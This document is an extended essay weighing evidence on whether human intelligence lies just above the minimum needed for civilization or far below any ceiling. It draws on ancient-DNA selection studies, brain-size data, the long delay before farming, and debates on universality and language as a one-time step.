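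To date the split, Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. Three used DNA that passes from mother to child, three used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, and nine used the whole genome. Each study's range had an older limit between 110,000 and 210,000 years ago and a younger limit between 53,000 and 178,000 years ago. From the medians, they estimated that the split happened about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000 years.

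The capacity for language existed by this date at the latest, and it could be much older. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that something like modern speech goes back about half a million years, to the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals. Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that the use of language set off the spread of symbolic behaviour about 100,000 years ago. Their date for the split can't support that, because it doesn't show when language began, and the North African beads are more than 135,000 years old.

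The inference assumes that the two sides of the split stayed apart, but they did not. The anthropologist Robert Foley, quoted by Nature Middle East (2017), describes early Africa as "a network of gene flow and isolation", and Khoisan peoples today have some ancestry from herders who arrived within about the last 2,000 years. A useful variant could have arisen on one side long after the split and crossed to the other. If it started there as one copy in 10,000, and its ratio to the older version rose by 1 per cent each generation, it would reach 99 per cent of copies in about 1,390 generations, or some 39,000 years. There has been enough time for that since 135,000 years ago, and perhaps even since 50,000 years ago.

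But a single variant that spread through the whole species so fast should have left a mark, because nearby DNA spreads with it and everyone ends up with the same long stretch around it. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such sweeps to be rare over the broad span of human evolution. This is evidence against the idea that one late mutation gave everyone a modern mind, but much weaker evidence against small shifts in thousands of variants, which leave hardly any mark.

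Klein's date is also hard to reconcile with human migration. People had already left Africa by around 70,000 years ago, as *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out, so a genetic change behind the European art of 40,000 years ago would have had to reach populations from southern Africa to Australia. Gene flow makes the date of 135,000 years uncertain, but it can hardly make a date of 40,000 plausible.

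Even a secure early date for the capacity for language would not show how well people used it. Two populations could both have had language when they separated, and both have become better at planning since. Parallel improvement in many separate populations would need a common cause, such as the demands of language itself, but the family tree of human populations does not rule it out.

### Have brains shrunk since the ice age?

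People in the last part of the ice age seem to have had larger brains than people today. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean braincase volume of 1,499 millilitres for 29 European-style Upper Palaeolithic skulls, from the period that began about 45,000 years ago. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease over the last 10,000 years at 100 to 150 millilitres, or about a tenth of the total and one standard deviation. Bodies also became smaller, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes the decrease in brain size as greater than this would explain.

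In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls from across human evolution and dated the decrease in brain size to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested, by analogy with ants, that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others and so needed smaller brains. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of these skulls came from roughly the last century, while very few came from much older periods. They reanalysed the *Homo sapiens* skulls and found no reduction at any time since the species began. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* uses a mathematical model of how brains and bodies grow that predicts a small fall of about 20 grams, starting around 180,000 years ago.

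The dispute over whether brains shrank has limited bearing on intelligence. Among living people, brain volume and test scores correlate at roughly 0.25. If that correlation were entirely causal and brains had shrunk by one standard deviation, average ability would have fallen by a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 4 IQ points. The fall would have happened while people were building the first cities, and it would be easy to miss among the effects of schooling and nutrition.

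### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA gives a more direct view of recent genetic change. Akbari and colleagues compared DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years with DNA from 6,438 living people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether knowing when a person lived helps predict whether they carried it, after accounting for their genetic similarity to everyone else. This test excludes variants that became common only because migrants brought them. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant more or less common.

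They also tested polygenic scores, which add up thousands of variants in a person's DNA, each weighted by its small statistical association with a trait in people today. The table shows how much some average scores changed, after allowing for migration and chance. The margins of error are about 0.1.

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change over 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score |
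|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Results on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

The rise in the scores for test results, income and schooling comes from very small changes at many places in the genome. It remains statistically significant until Akbari and colleagues leave out between 449 and 1,056 of those places. Nearly all of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago. For schooling, which has the best data, they repeated the test with genetic associations from East Asian populations, which have a separate history of migration, and from families, whose members share a background. Both supported the result, though the family evidence is weaker. They found no trend in the variants associated with brain volume.

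A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score implies a much smaller rise in ability. Genetic scores for intelligence account for roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the differences in test results between people of European descent, which is a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the rise predicts a gain of only about 3 IQ points. The true gain could be several times larger if the variants that the score misses moved in the same direction. That would be a real change in a few hundred generations, in line with the earlier estimate that weak selection could add up since farming began.

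It is far from clear that selection favoured intelligence. Most of the people in the study lived before there were schools or wages, so selection can't have favoured schooling or earnings as such. The variants that raise these three scores overlap heavily with those that protect against type 2 diabetes, so farmers' diet may have driven the selection instead. Akbari and colleagues could not tell whether selection favoured the cognitive or the non-cognitive traits that help people succeed at school. In Iceland over the last century, selection lowered the schooling score.

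These rates also can't be extended to earlier times. At 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years, the score would have risen by an implausible amount, more than 22 standard deviations, in the 300,000 years since Jebel Irhoud. Akbari and colleagues similarly argue that if selection on single variants had been this strong and steady for tens of thousands of years, populations would differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful. So either selection kept changing direction or it grew stronger after farming began. The study has no DNA older than 18,000 years, so it can't show whether minds changed in the long period before that.

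The test also can't show which populations are more intelligent, because it discards the differences between groups to isolate a trend over time. Height is an example of why this is necessary. The score for height appeared to change over time with overwhelming statistical significance, but the change disappeared with the correction for migration and ancestry. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the genetic part of the height difference between northern and southern Europe to ancestry from the Eurasian steppe, which explains it without selection.

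Comparisons between populations have further problems. Most variants in a score are only markers located near the variants that affect the trait, and a marker that predicts the trait in one population may not predict it in another. Studies of Europeans also miss variants that are rare in Europe but common elsewhere. Most research of this kind has covered Europe. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) began to widen the coverage by analyzing 7,244 people from five regions, and found 31 clear signals of selection.

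Even with better data, a score computed from DNA would still reflect differences between people who live in broadly similar conditions. Northern and southern Koreans were one population until 1945, but young adults in the South are now several centimetres taller on average than those in the North, a gap that no such score would have predicted.

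## What does the long delay show about how close humans are to the minimum?

The usual argument that humans are barely above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization assumes that a species starts one soon after becoming intelligent enough. *Homo sapiens* went about 288,000 years without farming. If people became intelligent enough only near the end of that time, the assumption holds, and they are probably still close to the minimum. If they were intelligent enough all along and lacked something else, they may have evolved well past the minimum before civilization began.

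### Reay's case for an early ability

In *How minimal is our intelligence?*, Douglas Reay asks why nobody built cities during the last interglacial. He finds no evidence that people were less intelligent then, and blames their diet instead. Human brains need a fatty acid called DHA, which is plentiful in fish. In his account, people had to stay near the lakes and rivers of central Africa to get enough DHA until about 80,000 years ago, when a new gene let their bodies make it from other foods. This let them cross the dry north and reach the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf where wild wheat and barley grew.

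Fossils contradict this. People lived at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco about 300,000 years ago, and at Skhul and Qafzeh in what is now Israel, within the Fertile Crescent, 100,000 to 120,000 years ago. The gene may have made it easier to live away from water, but people lived in the region without it.

Reay's wider argument still holds without the gene, because it depends on what a city needs. A large settlement has to get through several bad years in a row, so it needs good stores and more than one kind of long-lasting grain, in case a pest destroys one. Reay traces these stores from crude stone pits in about 9500 BC to buildings that, by 6000 BC, had raised floors and sealed ceramic containers that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. The improvement took 3,500 years, or about 125 generations, so it probably owed much more to practice than to genes. The people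 who dug the first pits could very likely have learned to build the later stores.

### An argument about the ice age

In 2025, commenters on a LessWrong post by Jan Christian Refsgaard about the statistics of raising IQ by gene editing debated this question. One defended the view that humans are the least intelligent species that could have developed civilization. Another objected that rising seas cut the Americas off from Asia around 11,000 BC, yet people in the Fertile Crescent and Mexico both began farming within the next few thousand years, as did about ten other groups. People had already lived in the Fertile Crescent for 40,000 to 50,000 years. The second commenter found it implausible that so many isolated populations became more intelligent at the same time, and thought it much more likely that they were already intelligent enough to farm and that a stable climate allowed them to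 start.

The defender agreed that the end of the ice age triggered farming, but said that the ice age lasted only from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, whereas apes took millions of years to evolve into humans. The ice age therefore held people back for only the last small part of that time. The defender also asked why, if human intelligence had stopped rising long before the ice age, nobody had farmed in the warm period that preceded it.

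Both could be right. Farming began at about the same time on several continents because the climate changed everywhere at once. This shows that people were ready by then, but not how long they had been ready. The family tree of human populations suggests they had been ready for at least 50,000 years. If they had been ready for only 50,000 or 100,000 years, they would have had little time to evolve beyond the minimum.

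If brains had kept growing at the same steady rate as before, fourfold in 5 million years, they would have gained about 3 per cent in volume in the 115,000 years since the ice age began. The effect on ability is harder to estimate. Brain volume in living adults has a standard deviation of about 130 millilitres and correlates with IQ at roughly 0.25, so a 3 per cent increase predicts only about one extra IQ point.

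That estimate is probably too low, because by the same rule, the whole difference between an ape's brain and a person's is worth only 30 points. Suppose instead that the difference is worth 300 points, an invented figure, and that it built up evenly over 5 million years.

| Time since people reached the threshold | Growth in brain volume | IQ gain from the correlation among living people | IQ gain if apes and humans differ by 300 points |
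|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | 1% | Less than 1 | 3 |
| 115,000 years | 3% | 1 | 7 |
| 300,000 years | 9% | 3 | 18 |
| 500,000 years | 15% | 5 | 30 |

If people reached the threshold just before the ice age, the average person today would be above it by less than the average difference between siblings, which is about 12 IQ points. On these figures, the defender is right that the ice age was too short to matter much, but only if people reached the threshold shortly before it began. The lower rows show what could have happened if they reached it much earlier.

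The calculation also wrongly assumes that brains kept growing. The people of Jebel Irhoud already had brains of modern size, so any later gain in ability must have come from something other than volume, such as changes in shape or wiring.

### Three accounts of the delay

If the ability to farm was old and only the conditions were missing, people could have farmed 300,000 years ago or even earlier, given the right climate, suitable plants and enough neighbours. The late start of farming then doesn't limit how far above the threshold humans are. If the least intelligent species that could have farmed lived half a million years ago, the bottom row of the table applies. A jump in ability, such as the one some writers attribute to language, could have put humans even further ahead.

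The last interglacial is the main evidence against this account. On the earlier assumption of one origin of farming in Africa per 10,000 stable years, people able to farm had a 37 per cent chance of not starting. If we begin with even odds that people could farm, Bayes' rule gives a 73 per cent chance that they couldn't yet. With an average of half an origin, which may be more realistic for so few people, the figure is 62 per cent. This evidence is modest, and it doesn't distinguish a lack of intelligence from a lack of skills.

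If people became intelligent enough for civilization as late as about 130,000 to 50,000 years ago, they are only slightly above the minimum. A commenter in the 2025 discussion suggested two ways this could have happened. People may have been nearly intelligent enough before the ice age, and 100,000 years of gradual evolution made up the difference. Or selection may have grown stronger or changed direction for a while, perhaps when the population shrank to very few people.

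Gradual evolution could have mattered even if it raised intelligence only slightly. If the average had been 7 IQ points lower before the ice age and the spread the same, people above 145 would have been about a fifth as common. A population crash is a less convincing explanation, because in a small population chance has more effect on which genes spread and selection has less. In addition, the sharpest crash of the period affected the people who left Africa, but farming also began independently south of the Sahara.

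**The ability was there, but culture had to accumulate.** The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Fear Made Farmers* (2010) that farming required behaviour that was mostly unnatural to foragers, in particular more self-control in following social norms. He attributes this extra self-control to religions whose gods punished wrongdoers and to dense communities that could credibly threaten to expel people, so his explanation doesn't require a change in the brain.

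Dense communities were largely a result of farming, though, so Hanson's explanation accounts better for how people kept farming than for how they started. But some foragers, such as the Natufians, lived close together in villages before anyone domesticated cereals. The role of gods is harder to check, since beliefs from before writing leave few traces.

Reay describes something similar for cities. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was a trading village 6,000 years ago and the heart of a city-state by 3000 BC. None of its main features, such as writing, trade and hierarchy, originated there, and Reay thinks that similar cultures, which he calls "false dawns", had appeared earlier but failed to spread. A reader objected that conquerors destroy their rivals' records and take credit for their inventions, so the first known city is probably not the first that existed. Reay replied that it is much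 harder to erase every archaeological trace of a large city inhabited for a thousand years. Either way, people needed several attempts at something they were already able to do. But these attempts all fell within a few thousand years, and cultural accumulation would have to explain a delay many times longer.

| Account | When people became intelligent enough | How far above the threshold they could be |
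|---|---|---|
| Old ability, missing conditions | 300,000 years ago or earlier | Possibly far above |
| Late ability | About 130,000 to 50,000 years ago | Slightly above |
| Culture had to accumulate | At least 50,000 years ago, perhaps much earlier | Possibly far above, unless cleverer people would have accumulated it much faster |

People alive today may also be above the minimum because selection continued after farming began. In a comment on Refsgaard's post, reproduced in *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith claims that average IQ in Europe, as measured in a modern environment, rose from about 70 to about 100 in the last 9,000 years. If so, people with an average IQ of about 70 took up farming, and living Europeans would be two standard deviations above them and therefore well above the minimum.

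But the graph GeneSmith relies on measures standard deviations of a genetic score, not of IQ. The score accounts for only a small part of the differences in IQ between people, so a rise of two standard deviations in the score would predict a gain of only 6 to 9 IQ points. The rise that Akbari and colleagues later published predicts a gain of about 3 points.

### Would cleverer people have farmed in the ice age?

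Reay's conclusion that today's gene variants for IQ would not have brought civilization much sooner is plausible, but it rests on comparing ancient people with people much like them, so we can't infer from it what a much more intelligent species would have done in the same climate.

Farming took several thousand years to develop in the Fertile Crescent, and the ice-age climate rarely stayed steady for that long. Cleverer people might have developed it before a steady spell ended. Suppose, using invented numbers, that steady spells lasted 500 years on average and ended at random, so the chance of a spell lasting at least t years is e^(−t/500). There would have been about 200 spells in 100,000 years. If farming takes 4,000 years to develop, only about one spell in 3,000 is long enough, and the chance of getting at least one such spell among the 200 is about 6 per cent. The chance rises to 39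 per cent for people who need 3,000 years, and to over 97 per cent for people who need 2,000.

In this example, a species that developed farming twice as fast would almost certainly have farmed during the ice age. But the example exaggerates what intelligence can do, because wild wheat takes many generations of planting and harvesting to become a crop, and low carbon dioxide reduces yields however intelligent the farmers are. Nobody knows how much of the time in the Fertile Crescent people spent working out how to farm and how much they spent waiting for the plants to change.

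Greater intelligence could also have made up for a small population. In Henrich's model of how groups lose skills, a skill that is hard to copy (α/β = 9) needs about 4,500 learners to persist. If cleverer learners made better copies and the ratio fell to 8, about 1,700 would be enough. An isolated population of 2,000 cleverer learners would then gradually improve a skill that the same number of less able learners would lose.

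The threshold is therefore higher in a bad climate or a small population than in a warm, crowded world. Humans were intelligent enough to start a civilization in the Holocene but apparently not in the ice age, so their intelligence lies between those two thresholds. If a modest increase in intelligence would have been enough to farm in the ice age, humans can't be far above the Holocene threshold, even if they had had the ability to farm for hundreds of thousands of years. If no realistic increase would have been enough, as Reay's view suggests, the failure to farm in the ice age doesn't usefully limit how far above the Holocene threshold humans could be.

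### Does a long plateau mean that intelligence had reached a ceiling?

Someone could also use the delay to argue that human intelligence is near the highest achievable. More than 10,000 generations of people lived between Jebel Irhoud and the first farms. If a better brain always helped its owner, selection had plenty of time to produce one. Brains grew no larger in that time, so perhaps no better brain was possible.

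The weak premise is that a better brain was always an advantage. Selection raises intelligence only while the added benefits to the individual outweigh the added drawbacks, measured in surviving children. Reay notes that the brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its oxygen and 25 per cent of its glucose. For a forager who was already good at finding food, the benefits of a still better brain may not have justified the extra food it needed.

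Sharing makes this more likely. Suppose a gene variant makes its owner inventive enough to increase the food of a band of 30 people by 1 per cent, but the owner's brain needs an extra 2 per cent of one person's food. The band gains 30 per cent of one person's food, fifteen times the extra amount the brain needs. But if everyone copies the invention and shares the food equally, the inventor gains only 1 per cent but needs an extra 2 per cent, so the variant tends to die out. Real selection would be less harsh, because relatives who carry the variant also benefit and inventors may gain prestige and more children. The example still shows how intelligence could stop rising even when more of it would be possible and useful to the group.

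Wild wolves also stayed roughly the same size for a very long time, because that size suited hunting in packs, though their bodies could have supported a much larger one. After people began to feed and breed them, some of their descendants grew far bigger, and some mastiffs now weigh twice as much as a typical wolf.

Some people also score 45 points or more above the average, and part of the difference is genetic. There would be little room for such scores if the average were near a ceiling. In western Eurasia, the variants associated with higher test scores became more common after farming began. Even if selection favoured them for a reason other than intelligence, they could not have spread if everyone had already carried them.

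Reay predicted such a change, arguing that if variants that raise IQ also increase energy use, average IQ should rise within a few generations when a population moves to a place where calories are easier to get. The timing fits, but his explanation is doubtful. Farming produced more food, but the population soon grew too, and early farmers were often shorter and worse fed than the foragers before them.

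In the 2025 exchange, both sides thought evolution was unlikely to have stopped exactly at the level of intelligence that farming requires. The objector inferred that humans had probably evolved past that level, and the defender inferred that evolution had not stopped. But if intelligence levelled off where it suited foragers, it could have stopped at any level. Only species that stopped above the threshold could ever farm, and even one that stopped far above it would have kept gathering food until the climate improved.

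## Could language or general reasoning be a step that happens only once?

The earlier estimate of a 24 per cent chance of a low ceiling depended mostly on the assumption that something might keep the ceiling close to the threshold. A step that can happen only once would do this. A region can get its first railway only once, and later lines rarely change it as much. If human ancestors gained something similar, such as language or the ability to reason about anything, the step that made civilization possible could also be the last large one.

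Anyone who defends this view has to argue both that the step was large and that no comparable step lies beyond it. The first claim is much easier to support than the second.

### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

The strongest version of the view is universality, the claim that a human mind with enough time and memory can understand anything that any mind could. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan used it in his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), where a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. The novel has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences.

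Egan holds a similar view outside his fiction. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that his 1988 Amiga 500, a home computer, could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects the same is true of minds. Aliens with a billion years' head start would know a great deal that people don't, but he thinks people could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

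This comparison rests on the Church–Turing thesis, which the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed independently in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that the thesis concerns "effective" methods, such as long division. Such a method consists of a finite number of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

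Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. To add 1 to a binary number, it starts at the rightmost digit and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, where it writes 1 and stops. So 1011 becomes 1100. According to the Church–Turing thesis, every effective method can be turned into a table of this kind.

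Turing also showed that one universal machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can, by reading that machine's table from its own tape and following it. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory, which is why an Amiga can imitate an iMac. A patient person with enough paper can follow any table too. If the laws of physics are computable, then in principle a person could work through every step of any other mind's thinking.

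In practice it would take far too long. Suppose a brain carries out 10^15 basic operations a second, a common rough guess, and a person with a pencil carries out one. Working through one second of the brain's thought would take the person about 32 million years, and an hour would take about eight times the age of the universe.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's speculation that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes his reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If they lack something that no automation could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to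 believing in the supernatural.

The second half of this reply is weak. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, which isn't supernatural, so one species can be unable to follow an explanation that another understands. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that people have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything that can be explained. He tentatively assumes this because people seem to have gained all their distinctive mental abilities in one jump, and he knows of no plausible argument that these abilities exist at different levels.

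### A genius on paper tape

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and he thinks some never could. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could simulate the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because their own brain would contain no usable representation of its ideas.

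The Church–Turing thesis supports this objection. It is about methods that require no insight to follow, so being able to follow them all doesn't show insight. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would be past the same threshold, as most complex systems are. This is plausible for a mouse's brain cells, which an engineer might in principle wire up to run any program, but doubtful for the mouse itself, since nobody has taught one to follow written rules.

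Deutsch distinguishes understanding from following rules, and he argues that added speed and memory can become part of the person. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why machines would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch said that all hardware limits come down to speed and memory, which engineers could add to a brain. He said that if someone were born without the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, a device could work out which signals that part would have sent, and the person would then have the insight.

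One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that if hardware slowly extended his brain until the hardware felt like part of his mind, his future self could understand anything. But he argues that his future self might not be able to explain it to his present self, just as he could not have explained to his kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, reveals about semiconductors.

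With this defence, universality becomes a claim about improved brains, and unaided people could still be far below the ceiling. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. The important difference between apes and people would then be in the program, and a better program than the human one might exist. A reader of the Egan interview gave the example of the chess program Rybka, which played about 400 Elo points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware, meaning odds of 10 to 1 in its favour.

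Another reader objected that understanding a problem requires holding enough of it in mind at once. People can hold about four unrelated items in mind, which form 6 pairs, whereas 40 items form 780. Someone with a notebook could check those pairs one by one and never notice a pattern that a mind holding all 40 items would see. People partly overcome this limit by learning to treat many items as one, as practised readers do when they take in whole words instead of letters. Nobody knows whether that works for every problem.

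Patel also asked about people who struggle with much simpler tasks. In a national survey, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored in the lowest literacy group and couldn't, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that a problem this common must lie in what people have learned and want to learn. He compared these people with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it. Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some unnoticed trait the twins share.

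That is possible, but genetic differences in how easily people learn are a simpler explanation. Such differences could be compatible with universality, which implies only that everyone could learn any subject given enough time. But someone who would need 300 years to learn quantum computing will never learn it.

*Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, in The Decoder, describes a similar argument between two leading AI researchers in December 2025. LeCun, who was leaving Meta, said that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines" that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries news, LeCun accepted this in theory but said that brains are very inefficient at most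 problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

LeCun is right about the fraction, but it hardly matters to how high intelligence can go. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs generally takes 2^60 bits to write down, perhaps a thousand times more than a brain could store. With 200 inputs, the rule would take more bits than there are atoms in the Earth, so no machine on Earth could store it either. Nearly all such rules are also patternless and useless. Human inefficiency matters more, because a mind that was efficient where people are slow could achieve far more, even if people could in principle understand everything it understood.

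Yudkowsky thinks that if there is a true threshold of generality, humans are below it. A mind above it could quickly give itself suitable concepts for almost any solvable problem, perhaps by rewriting its own program. He sees one plausible argument that the gap between humans and such a mind is narrow, which is that a more general mind would gain little if human-level reasoning were enough to understand nearly everything useful that physics allows. All the future technologies people can imagine seem within reach of human abstraction, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence, because people wouldn't have imagined a technology they couldn't grasp.

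### Was language the last large step?

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a LessWrong post that its writer calls free speculation, proposes language as the one-time step. If only humans had an innate ability to use complex language, and they were otherwise about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, they would still be the only primates to reach the Moon, because only they could build up knowledge over generations. The writer thinks this fits roughly everything we observe.

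Suppose people achieve 1,000 times as much as apes, an invented figure. If better brains account for all of that difference, another improvement of the same size would produce a mind that achieves 1,000 times as much as people. But if language multiplies achievement by 667 and better brains by only 1.5, another such improvement in brains would produce a mind that achieves only 1.5 times as much as people. The post therefore predicts "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

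The direct evidence about people without language is poor. The post mentions feral children, who grew up among animals and reportedly solved problems no better than animals do, but these stories are badly documented. Genie, an American girl whose family kept her in isolation until she was 13, never fully acquired a first language. At 14, her mental age was between 5 and 8 by some estimates. She had also suffered severe abuse and had very little stimulation, so her case can't show what the lack of language did.

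The writer says the argument needs only the weaker claim that language is a great advantage whatever else a species has. Orangutans with language might in time outcompete humans without it, so the Moon landing doesn't show how much better a single human brain is than an ape's. This is a good reason not to judge brains by what civilizations achieve, but it doesn't show that the difference between brains is small. The figure of 1.5 is only a guess. A commenter pointed out that people can learn many things that no one can teach an animal, and doubted that communication is separate from the rest of intelligence.

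Differences among people suggest that language was not the last large gain. Von Neumann shared a language and access to journals with his colleagues, and his brain can't have been twice the average size. Yet Yudkowsky observes that his scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person of his time. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether such a brain indicated "a species superior to that of man". Output exaggerates differences in ability, since the first person to solve a problem usually gets all the credit. Even so, a difference this large would be strange if human intelligence were near a ceiling, as would the spread of test scores.

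The post's writer does expect machines to run faster than people, have more memory, and benefit from being copied and restored from saved versions. The writer even thinks that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth. A commenter argued that the distinction between geniuses and gods then disappears, because a genius who thinks 10,000 times faster (a year's thinking in under an hour), in 10,000 copies, would be a god.

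### Does human power come from culture?

Henrich's model shows how small groups can lose skills. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue more broadly that human success comes from sharing information in communities over generations, not from innate brainpower. They call the resulting network of minds a "collective brain". Its rate of innovation depends on its size, how connected its members are, how well they teach one another and how differently they think.

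There is good evidence that people depend on knowledge no individual worked out. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people in South America developed a long process to remove it. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people who ate it suffered cyanide poisoning. *Joseph Henrich*, a 2025 interview by Patel, discusses this case and that of the Hadza in Tanzania, who make good bows but couldn't tell researchers what would happen with a different wood. It also mentions European explorers who starved where foragers had lived for thousands of years.

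Many inventions also had several inventors. Henrich and Muthukrishna list calculus, the telephone and natural selection, and infer that the necessary ideas were already in circulation and mattered more than any particular genius. But both inventors of calculus, Newton and Leibniz, were exceptional even among the well-educated people who knew the same mathematics. Multiple invention shows that no single genius was indispensable, but not that ordinary people would have done as well.

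American patent data from 1880 to 1940 show the effect of population size more directly. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where residents had more varied surnames, which the researchers used as a sign of varied backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more if they lived in a more diverse county. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also used changes in immigration that had little to do with innovation, such as those caused by famines in Europe and Asia.

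If this account is right, the limit on individual intelligence matters less than it seems, because a civilization can keep improving even if its members don't become more intelligent. But the account doesn't imply that this limit is near the human level. Henrich and Muthukrishna attribute the 56 billion neurons that human ancestors gained over about two million years to the benefits of learning from others. A brain that was even better at learning might therefore get more out of the same culture.

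*Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong post, makes the stronger claim that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". On this view, people merely have an instinct to imitate, and they copied nearly everything clever they do. Even counting to a hundred is a tool nobody would invent alone, and the Romans never arrived at the numerals schoolchildren now use. The post concludes that a lack of data limits all minds, including machine minds. It asks whether readers would rather have all the research papers of the next fifty years or an IQ of 200.

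The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months in the early 1930s. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke. *Limits to Learning* can explain this by her lack of an instinct to imitate. But that would still mean that chimpanzees and humans learn very different amounts from the same experience, and how much someone learns from experience is a large part of what most people mean by intelligence. The post also accepts that a larger artificial neural network learns more from the same data, which suggests that a better brain would learn more even if the data stayed the same.

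The limit on data matters where knowledge depends on slow experiments, as in much of medicine, but it matters less where a machine can test its own ideas. According to the post, the program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days because it could generate data by playing against itself. Mathematics is similar in one respect, since a computer can check a proof without new observations of the world.

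### One per cent past the threshold, or 99?

Yudkowsky describes a debate in which a defender of the narrow gap argues that people are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so better brains may explain less of the Moon landing than it seems. A critic answers that communication isn't enough, because even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

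The defender grants that both are needed, but says that people have already crossed the threshold of being able to build up knowledge, and that crossing it can't bring the same gain twice. The critic replies that people may be only 1 per cent of the way from this threshold to the limit, and that thousands of Einsteins who could copy complete skills into one another's minds would be much further along.

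But the defender says that accumulating the first 1 per cent of knowledge could matter more than accumulating all the rest. A thousand minds that accumulate 1 per cent of their knowledge might outdo a hundred million that accumulate none, while a thousand that accumulate all of it might not outdo a hundred million that accumulate 1 per cent. The critic replies that real communication is noisy and inefficient, which makes such a clean result unlikely. The critic also asks why, if speech was the one great step, the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing.

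A simple model can show how far both sides could be right. Suppose each generation passes on a share f of what it knows. If each generation also discovers a fixed amount, say 1 unit, knowledge settles at 1/(1 − f). If its discoveries instead equal 5 per cent of the previous generation's knowledge, knowledge is multiplied by f + 0.05 each generation, so it grows only if f is above 95 per cent.

| Share passed on | Final knowledge, with fixed discoveries | Change over 100 generations, if discoveries add 5% |
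|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Dies out |
| 1% | 1.01 | Dies out |
| 90% | 10 | Falls to 0.6% |
| 96% | 25 | Grows 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 | Grows 50 times |
| 100% | No limit | Grows 130 times |

The right-hand column shows a real one-time threshold at 95 per cent, below which knowledge dies out and above which it accumulates. Yet a population that only just crosses it, at 96 per cent, gains far less over 100 generations than one at 99 per cent. The defender is right that better copying can add only so much, because even perfect copying raises growth only to 5 per cent a generation. Further gains have to come from more discoveries or shorter generations. A hundred human generations last about 2,800 years, but machines that needed a week for each round of learning and copying would finish a hundred rounds in under two years, unless experiments slowed them down.

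Commenters on *How Smart Are Humans?* add that machines could share knowledge far better than people can. Speech carries only about 40 bits of information a second, and training a student to the level of an outstanding scientist takes decades and usually fails. A machine can be copied without losing anything, and it may also be possible to merge two machine minds.

Deutsch accepts that copying would increase creativity but doubts that it would cause an explosion. When the investor Naval (2024) asked him in *The Deutsch Files III* about minds that could multiply without limit, he replied that a copy either shares the original's computer, leaving each with half the memory and processing, or needs its own. This limits how fast the number of minds could grow, but it doesn't limit intelligence, and a computer may cost much less than raising and teaching a child for twenty years.

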